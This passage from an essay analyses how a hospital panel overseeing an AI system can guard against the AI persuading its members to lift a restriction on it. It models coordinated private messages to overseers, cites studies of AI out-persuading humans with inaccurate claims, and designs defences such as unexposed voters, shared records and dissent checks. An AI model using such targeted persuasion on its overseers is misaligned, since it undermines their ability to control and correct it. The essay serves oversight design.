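The model also assumes that the overseers know only what the AI tells them, but the nurse has seen the system confuse two test codes. Suppose each overseer checks every request and independently discovers half of the undeserving ones. Under the coordinated strategy, an undeserving request passes only if both overseers who received a recommendation miss the problem, which happens a quarter of the time. The AI's success rate drops from 75% to 41%. Under shared address, an undeserving request passes if at least two of the three overseers miss the problem,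 which happens half the time, and the rate drops from 60% to 45%. Private address is now worse for the AI because it had persuaded only the minimum number of overseers, so the request fails if either of them finds the problem.

The AI could adapt to the checks by recommending requests to more people. It might also recommend more undeserving requests, since an overseer who has checked and found no problems has good reason to trust a recommendation more than before. The example also assumes that the overseers look in different places. If all three consult the same incomplete log, they will miss the same problems.

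### How persuasive AI systems are in conversation

In these models a message is only a signal, and how well the AI argues makes no difference. Real overseers would have conversations with the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on such conversations, from four experiments with 6,923 people.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

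| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

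The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each type of persuader was, but this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

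For an oversight panel, the most worrying result is that people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

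Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people switched from opposing a proposal to supporting it, which a 13-point shift on a scale does not show. Of those initially opposed, 48% switched after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different kinds of human persuader. If three overseers all opposed a request and each switched independently at these rates, the AI would win a majority 47% of the time and a human persuader 15% to 27% of the time. Overseers who expect to defend their votes may be harder to move than paid survey participants discussing national policy.

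The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changed what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a panel that votes within hours of talking to the AI.

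### Whether tailoring adds much

In private, the AI can also tailor its argument to each overseer, for example by stressing patients' rights to one and staff workload to another. The results of two large experiments seem to differ on how much this helps.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

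*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and far larger study by Hackenburg and another team, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Personalisation made little difference to persuasion, typically less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

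The larger study gives the better estimate of how much tailoring adds on average, but both studies mostly involved strangers and general information about them. An AI system that has worked with the nurse for a year may have information about which arguments she has accepted before, and neither experiment tested the effect of that kind of information.

The three-overseer model involves no tailoring, since the overseers are identical and the AI picks its two targets at random. Private address still raises the AI's success rate from 60% to 75%. A hospital that stopped the AI from using personal information would therefore not remove this advantage.

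No published experiment appears to have tested a Delphi panel or a nominal group against an AI that persuades its members separately. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants each talked to a persuader alone and never voted as a group, so their results show how strong private persuasion can be but not whether it works better on a panel than shared persuasion. A direct test would give panels requests whose merits the experimenters know, and vary whether members see each other's conversations with the AI. If the AI were coordinating its private messages as in the model, votes to approve undeserving requests would be split more often than votes to approve deserving ones.

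## Designing a panel against shared persuasion

If a hospital lets overseers hear the AI system's case for lifting the ban, it cannot stop that case from influencing them. It can, however, count some votes cast by overseers who have not heard the case, and record what every overseer thought beforehand. The procedure below does both with nine overseers. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure, and some of its steps have better support than others.

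| Step | Threat it meets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a facilitator independent of the AI, and fix the question and the voting rule | Someone shapes the summary or the rule to suit the result | Experiments with false feedback |
| 2. Each overseer privately records a judgment and reasons | The AI's view becomes everyone's starting point | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| 3. Draw lots for four overseers who will vote without hearing the AI | One argument misleads the whole panel | Arithmetic and a simulation |
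| 4. The AI writes to the other five, who all see every message | The AI tells members different things | Persuasion theory and a legal precedent |
| 5. An independent critic answers the AI | Members see only the facts the AI chose | Indirect evidence from experiments |
| 6. All nine vote privately, and the facilitator reports the two groups separately | A large majority hides the effect of one argument | Arithmetic |
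| 7. Everyone receives the full record, and the facilitator checks it for warning signs | Nobody notices the influence | Experiments and simulations |

### First judgments, and who holds them

Before the AI sends anything, the overseers read an evidence file written by hospital staff. Each then records a vote, a level of confidence and reasons. The form needs a "cannot judge" box at this stage. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which merely having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a hard question unanswered. Putting money at stake did not restore it.

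In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was right about the first two and wrong about the third. On the third defendant, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, showed the same pattern when people gave their judgments on a scale from 0 to 100.

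The advantage mostly disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, against 34% of the others at the corresponding stage, and chance could explain that difference. Writing down a judgment kept a record of it but did little to stop its author from being swayed. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Far more chose "medium" probability of guilt, so the hospital should look for overseers who moved to the middle as well as those who changed sides.

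Judging first can reduce accuracy when the AI is right. In the same experiment, 63% of those who saw the AI's assessment first judged both of the other defendants correctly, against 35% of those who judged first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found a smaller effect among 70 American doctors, who consulted a version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who consulted it before scored 85% overall and those who consulted it after scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group scored 8.9 points higher. That AI was better than unaided doctors and had nothing to gain from their answers. The hospital's AI is asking for a restriction on itself to be lifted, which is a reason to have the panel judge first despite the possible loss of accuracy.

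People may also cling to whatever they wrote first. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers, from only 27 people, that differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching. Everyone had given a first answer, so the analysis cannot show that writing one down causes the clinging. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites studies in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgment, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong initial disagreement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had recorded an assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence. People therefore seem to cling only partially to their first answers. Asking for a probability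 as well as a vote should reduce this, because an overseer can then move from 20% to 45% without announcing that she was wrong.

The AI should not see these first judgments. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in a sample of cases where it received those answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. An AI seeking permission could also use the overseers' answers to choose its arguments. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an AI that explained why its choice was better than the one a person had just made. These people relied on its wrong suggestions about as much as people who had not decided first, although earlier research had found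 that deciding first reduces such reliance.

The facilitator has to keep the panelists' first judgments where the AI cannot read them. The facilitator therefore cannot be the AI, a copy of it, or any software it can query. Invented feedback has shifted panels' judgments in past experiments, so a compromised facilitator would undermine every later step.

### Leaving four overseers unexposed

After the overseers submit their first judgments, the facilitator draws lots to decide which five will hear the AI (the exposed members) and which four will not. Drawing lots stops the AI from preparing for particular people and makes the two groups comparable.

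The earlier illustration assumed that overseers are right 70% of the time without the AI, 90% after a sound case and 30% after a misleading one, with independent errors in each situation. The same figures can be applied to a mixed panel of nine, in which five members are exposed to the AI's case and four are not. The majority is right when at least five members are right, so if *x* of the exposed members are right, a correct majority requires at least 5 − *x* of the unexposed members to be right too.

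| Exposed members who are right | Chance after a sound case | Chance after a misleading case | Chance that enough unexposed members are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 13.2% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 30.9% | 65.2% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 16.8% | 0% |

Multiplying each chance in the second column by the chance in the same row of the last column, and adding the results, gives the mixed panel a 98.8% chance of being right when the AI does not mislead. The same calculation with the third column gives 43.9% when the AI does mislead. If the AI misleads in a fraction *m* of cases, the panel is right with probability 0.988 × (1 − *m*) + 0.439 × *m*.

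| How often the AI misleads | None exposed | Five exposed, four not | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| 20% | 90% | 88% | 82% |

Of these three panels, the mixed one is best when the AI misleads between about 3% and 16% of the time. Below that range, the main effect of including unexposed members is that the panel loses useful information, which lowers its accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Above it, five exposed members are too many. At 20%, a panel with three exposed members and six unexposed would be right 91% of the time, slightly better than one that never heard the AI.

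The range depends heavily on the assumed accuracies, as changing one at a time shows.

| Assumption | Mixed panel is best when the AI misleads |
|---|---|
| As above | 3 to 16% of the time |
| Overseers are right 10% of the time after a misleading case, not 30% | 8 to 10% |
| Overseers are right 55% of the time after a misleading case | 7 to 40% |
| Unexposed overseers are right 60% of the time, not 70% | 10 to 37% |

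A hospital won't know these rates when it sets up the panel. The argument for a mixed panel is that it loses little if the AI is honest and limits the damage if the AI sometimes isn't. If the AI misleads half the time, no panel member should hear from it.

Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, reached a similar result by simulation. An AI agent makes a proposal, and three AI reviewers, each right 90% of the time alone, vote on it. When the reviewers copied the proposer 80% of the time instead of never, the majority's error rate rose from 3.5% to 9.6%. Unanimous agreement with the proposer also rose, from 69% to 91%, so the panel looked more certain while making more errors. When reviewers voted blind, the error rate stayed at 3.5%. The model favours blind review more than a real panel would, because copying in the model passes on no information about the task, while real overseers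 can learn something from a sound argument.

The calculation also assumes that the AI has not already influenced the four unexposed overseers. An overseer who has worked with the AI for a year may already have absorbed its view of the ban, like the trainees whose errors stayed correlated after they had learned from AI-annotated scans. The hospital could recruit some overseers from wards that do not use the system and draw lots separately for them and for regular users.

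### One record of everything the AI says

The five exposed members receive every message the AI sends to any of them, and every reply. As the persuasion model showed, this removes the AI's advantage from coordinating different private messages, provided the members read what they receive before they vote.

American administrative law has dealt with the same problem in human form. When a federal agency has to decide a matter after a formal hearing, a company with an interest in the result would like a quiet word with the officials. Congress restricted this in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, as Judge Edwards notes in a later court opinion. The rule is 5 U.S.C. 557(d), and the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* gives its text. It has several parts that a hospital could copy:

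- Interested outsiders may not communicate privately about the merits with anyone likely to take part in the decision, and those officials may not do so with them.
- An official who receives or makes such a communication must put it on the public record. This covers written messages, memoranda of spoken ones, and all the responses.
- The agency may require a party that knowingly broke the rule to show why it should not lose its claim as a result.
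- The rule applies at the latest from the announcement of the hearing, and earlier for a person who knows that an announcement is coming.

The requirement to record responses is easy to overlook. If an overseer asks the AI how many patients have been harmed by waiting, she reveals what would persuade her, so her colleagues should see the question too. The hospital can also adopt the penalty, refusing to consider a request for some months if the AI lobbies for it outside the agreed channel.

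The start date is harder to copy. An outside company has little ordinary business with a judge, but the AI may talk to the nurse every day about her patients. It could mention in each report how long the patients have been waiting, weeks before it asks for anything. The hospital would need to keep the AI's routine messages to overseers and let the panel search them, which is at least easier than reconstructing a spoken conversation between two people.

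A total ban on private contact may be excessive for small decisions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, recommended against a general prohibition for less formal rulemaking. It was still concerned that private contacts may influence officials in secret, that courts may lack the information when they review the decision, and that other interested people cannot reply effectively to what they have not heard. For a minor permission, the hospital could allow private conversations and publish them before the vote.

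The hospital can give every member full disclosure and still keep four of them unexposed until they have voted. The other members see the record before they vote, while these four see it only after the facilitator has locked their votes. If one of the four then finds a bad premise, the hospital can suspend the decision and run the panel again. A changed vote should not replace the locked one, because that member has now heard the AI.

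The AI may also raise a true fact that the unexposed members need. Staff can verify it and add it to everyone's evidence file before the vote, as long as they also look for facts on the other side. The AI will still have some influence, since it chose where the staff looked.

### Other AI advisers and critics

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether adding more AI systems dilutes the influence of one, using 348 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again.

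Three advisers improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks, from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from 64% to 68% on dating. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, the advice did not make people more accurate.

Agreement among the AIs was powerful. Where a person's first answer was right and most of a three-AI panel was wrong, the person kept the right answer only 21 to 42% of the time if the AIs were unanimous, depending on the task. If one AI dissented, this rose to 60 to 75%. But a dissenting AI also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right. On income, they switched to the correct answer 46% of the time with a dissenter and 90% without one. A dissenter therefore seems to make people trust themselves more, whether or not they should. (Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent at random, so the unanimous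 cases may also have been easier.)

These advisers were simple statistical models, chosen because their predictions varied, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Language models are likely to agree more because their errors are correlated. Three similar models backing the hospital's AI would add pressure but little evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that copies of an AI could create an "artificial majority". If the hospital adds one AI, it should come from a different developer and be assigned to argue for keeping the ban.

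The experiment did not test a critic of this kind, but the nine-overseer figures give a rough idea of when one would help. Suppose all nine hear both sides, and the critic raises their accuracy after a misleading case from 30% to 55% but lowers it after a sound case from 90% to 80% by casting doubt on good arguments. If the AI misleads 20% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time, up from 82% without the critic. If the critic raises accuracy after a misleading case only to 40%, the majority is right 84% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from lifting the overseers above 50%, so a weak critic may make the process look balanced without improving its accuracy much.

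The order in which members read the two sides probably matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shoppers read them first, and much less after they had read other customers' reviews. Shopping is very different from oversight, but the result supports giving the exposed members the critic's case before the AI's. This order favors the critic, which suits a hospital that would rather keep a needless ban for a few months than lift a necessary one.

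### Counting the votes

A simple majority rule treats wrongly lifting the ban and wrongly keeping it as equally bad, which may not suit a hospital. The table shows, under the same assumptions, how often a mixed panel would lift the ban wrongly, after a misleading case for lifting it, and correctly, after a sound one.

| Votes needed to lift the ban | Lifted after a misleading case | Lifted after a sound case |
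|---|---|---|
| Any five of nine | 56% | 99% |
| Three of five exposed and two of four unexposed | 29% | 91% |
| Three of five exposed and three of four unexposed | 7% | 65% |
| All nine | 0.1% | 14% |

The second rule is reasonable for a permission the hospital can withdraw next week, and the third for a decision it could not easily reverse. Unanimity blocks nearly everything, including most requests the panel ought to grant. The hospital has to choose a rule before the AI makes its case, or people's views on the request will shape which rule they argue for.

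Whatever the rule, the facilitator should report the two groups' votes separately. A six-to-three vote for lifting the ban is less reassuring if the exposed members voted five to nothing for it and the unexposed members voted three to one against. The groups conflict when most exposed members are on one side and at least three of the four unexposed members are on the other. With these figures, a conflict occurs in 9% of cases after a sound argument and 56% after a misleading one. If the AI misleads 20% of the time, a conflict raises the probability that it has done so to 61%.

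When there is a conflict, the overall majority is right only 67% of the time, compared with 93% when there is none. The sensible response is for the hospital to postpone the decision and have someone check the AI's premises one by one. The moral part of the question may have no right answer, but a conflict still shows that the result depends on who heard the argument.

The margin of the vote among unexposed members matters more than how many of them there are. In the model of Sasahara and colleagues, if two answers start out equally likely and independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a two-vote majority is right 84% of the time, whether the vote is eight to six or three to one. The four unexposed members are therefore worth listening to despite their small number.

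### Shifts and borrowed reasons

The first judgments let the facilitator measure how far each overseer moved. If the five exposed members moved independently and were equally likely to move either way, all five would move in the same direction about once in 16 decisions. A shared shift is a reason to examine the argument, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a sound argument should also move everyone the same way.

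The unexposed members serve as a comparison because they vote a second time without having heard the AI. If exposed members become 12 points more favourable to lifting the ban on average, and unexposed members 2 points, contact with the AI accounts for roughly 10 of those 12 points. Nine people are too few to give a reliable figure from one decision, but the average over 20 decisions would show whether the AI consistently makes overseers more willing to give it freedom.

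AI advice can pull people toward one answer without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for giving one answer, so people made more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other, but performed equally well overall. A hospital should therefore count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately whenever the right answer later becomes known.

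The hospital should also count the overseers who started out right and became wrong after contact with the system. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, such errors were rare, and clinicians who used the AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, against 37.2% without it. The hospital still needs its own count, because a trial of a tool that suggests diagnoses provides little evidence about a system arguing for its own permissions.

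Members' written reasons can show whether their votes are independent. Suppose all five exposed members now write that waiting harms 140 patients a year, a figure none of them mentioned at first. The claim may well be true, but all five votes rest on it, so the facilitator should have someone check it against the hospital's records before counting the votes as five separate judgments. Five different reasons are reassuring only if the record shows that the AI did not supply them all.

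Without first judgments, the hospital could not tell whether reviewers agreed because they copied or because they made the same mistakes. Wang gives an example with one AI proposer and one reviewer. In one version, the two often make the same mistakes, but the reviewer never copies the proposer. In the other, they seldom make the same mistakes independently, but the reviewer copies 80% of the time. Both versions produce exactly the same pattern of votes and right answers, but blind voting would help only in the second. Wang also warns against sending cases to a human only when reviewers disagree, because copying removes the disagreement that would have sent the case to a human.

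### The dissent deficit

Over many decisions, the hospital can also check its exposed members for a dissent deficit, meaning fewer splits with at least two members on each side than independent judges would show. For *K* independent members who are each right with probability *p*, and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of a split is

1 − *q*^(*K*−1) × (*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1) × (*Kq* + *p*).

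The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one member is right and that at most one is wrong. For nine members with an average accuracy of 78%, the formula gives the 62% mentioned earlier, compared with 34% for the nine overseers who all heard the AI. Over 20 questions, those overseers would split about 7 times, while independent judges would average 12 splits. Independent judges would split 7 or fewer times only about 1% of the time.

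Easy questions can produce the same shortage of splits without any persuasion. Suppose nine independent overseers answer 100 questions. They all answer 56 easy ones correctly and guess on the other 44, so their average accuracy is again 78%. They never split on the easy questions and split on 96% of the hard ones, which makes 42% overall. A hospital that expected 62% would suspect the AI of persuading the overseers, even though none of them had spoken to it.

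Trick questions can produce exactly the same split rate as a persuasive AI. If each overseer were right 90% of the time on the easy 80% of questions and 30% of the time on the other 20%, which were trick questions, the panel would split in 34% of cases with no AI involved. The split rate shows that something makes the overseers err together, but we cannot tell from it what the cause is.

Sasahara and colleagues recommend sorting questions by difficulty before making the comparison. The hospital can also use its first judgments as a baseline, because easy questions produce few splits both before and after contact. In the illustration, splits would fall from 80% to 34% of cases on the same questions, though part of that drop comes from greater accuracy.

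Unequal skill can also distort the test's result. One weak overseer who often dissents alone produces many eight-to-one votes, which do not count as splits. If the hospital records each member's accuracy, it can calculate the expected split rate from those figures instead of the average.

The deficit is also a poor measure of how serious the problem is. Sasahara and colleagues convert it into the number of independent members who would split as often, which is between five and six for a 34% split rate and 78% accuracy. But the correlation between the same overseers' errors made them worth only 2.4 independent judgments, so a hospital that relied on splits alone would underestimate their dependence.

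A normal split rate does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues describe four advisers who are all correct 50% of the time, split two against two 40% of the time, and are all wrong 10% of the time. Each is correct 70% of the time and their errors are positively correlated, yet they split 40% of the time, compared with 26% for independent advisers. An AI that sends coordinated private messages could have a similar effect, because it persuades only as many overseers as it needs and leaves the rest opposed. The hospital should therefore investigate when splits are unexpectedly common as well as when they are unexpectedly rare.
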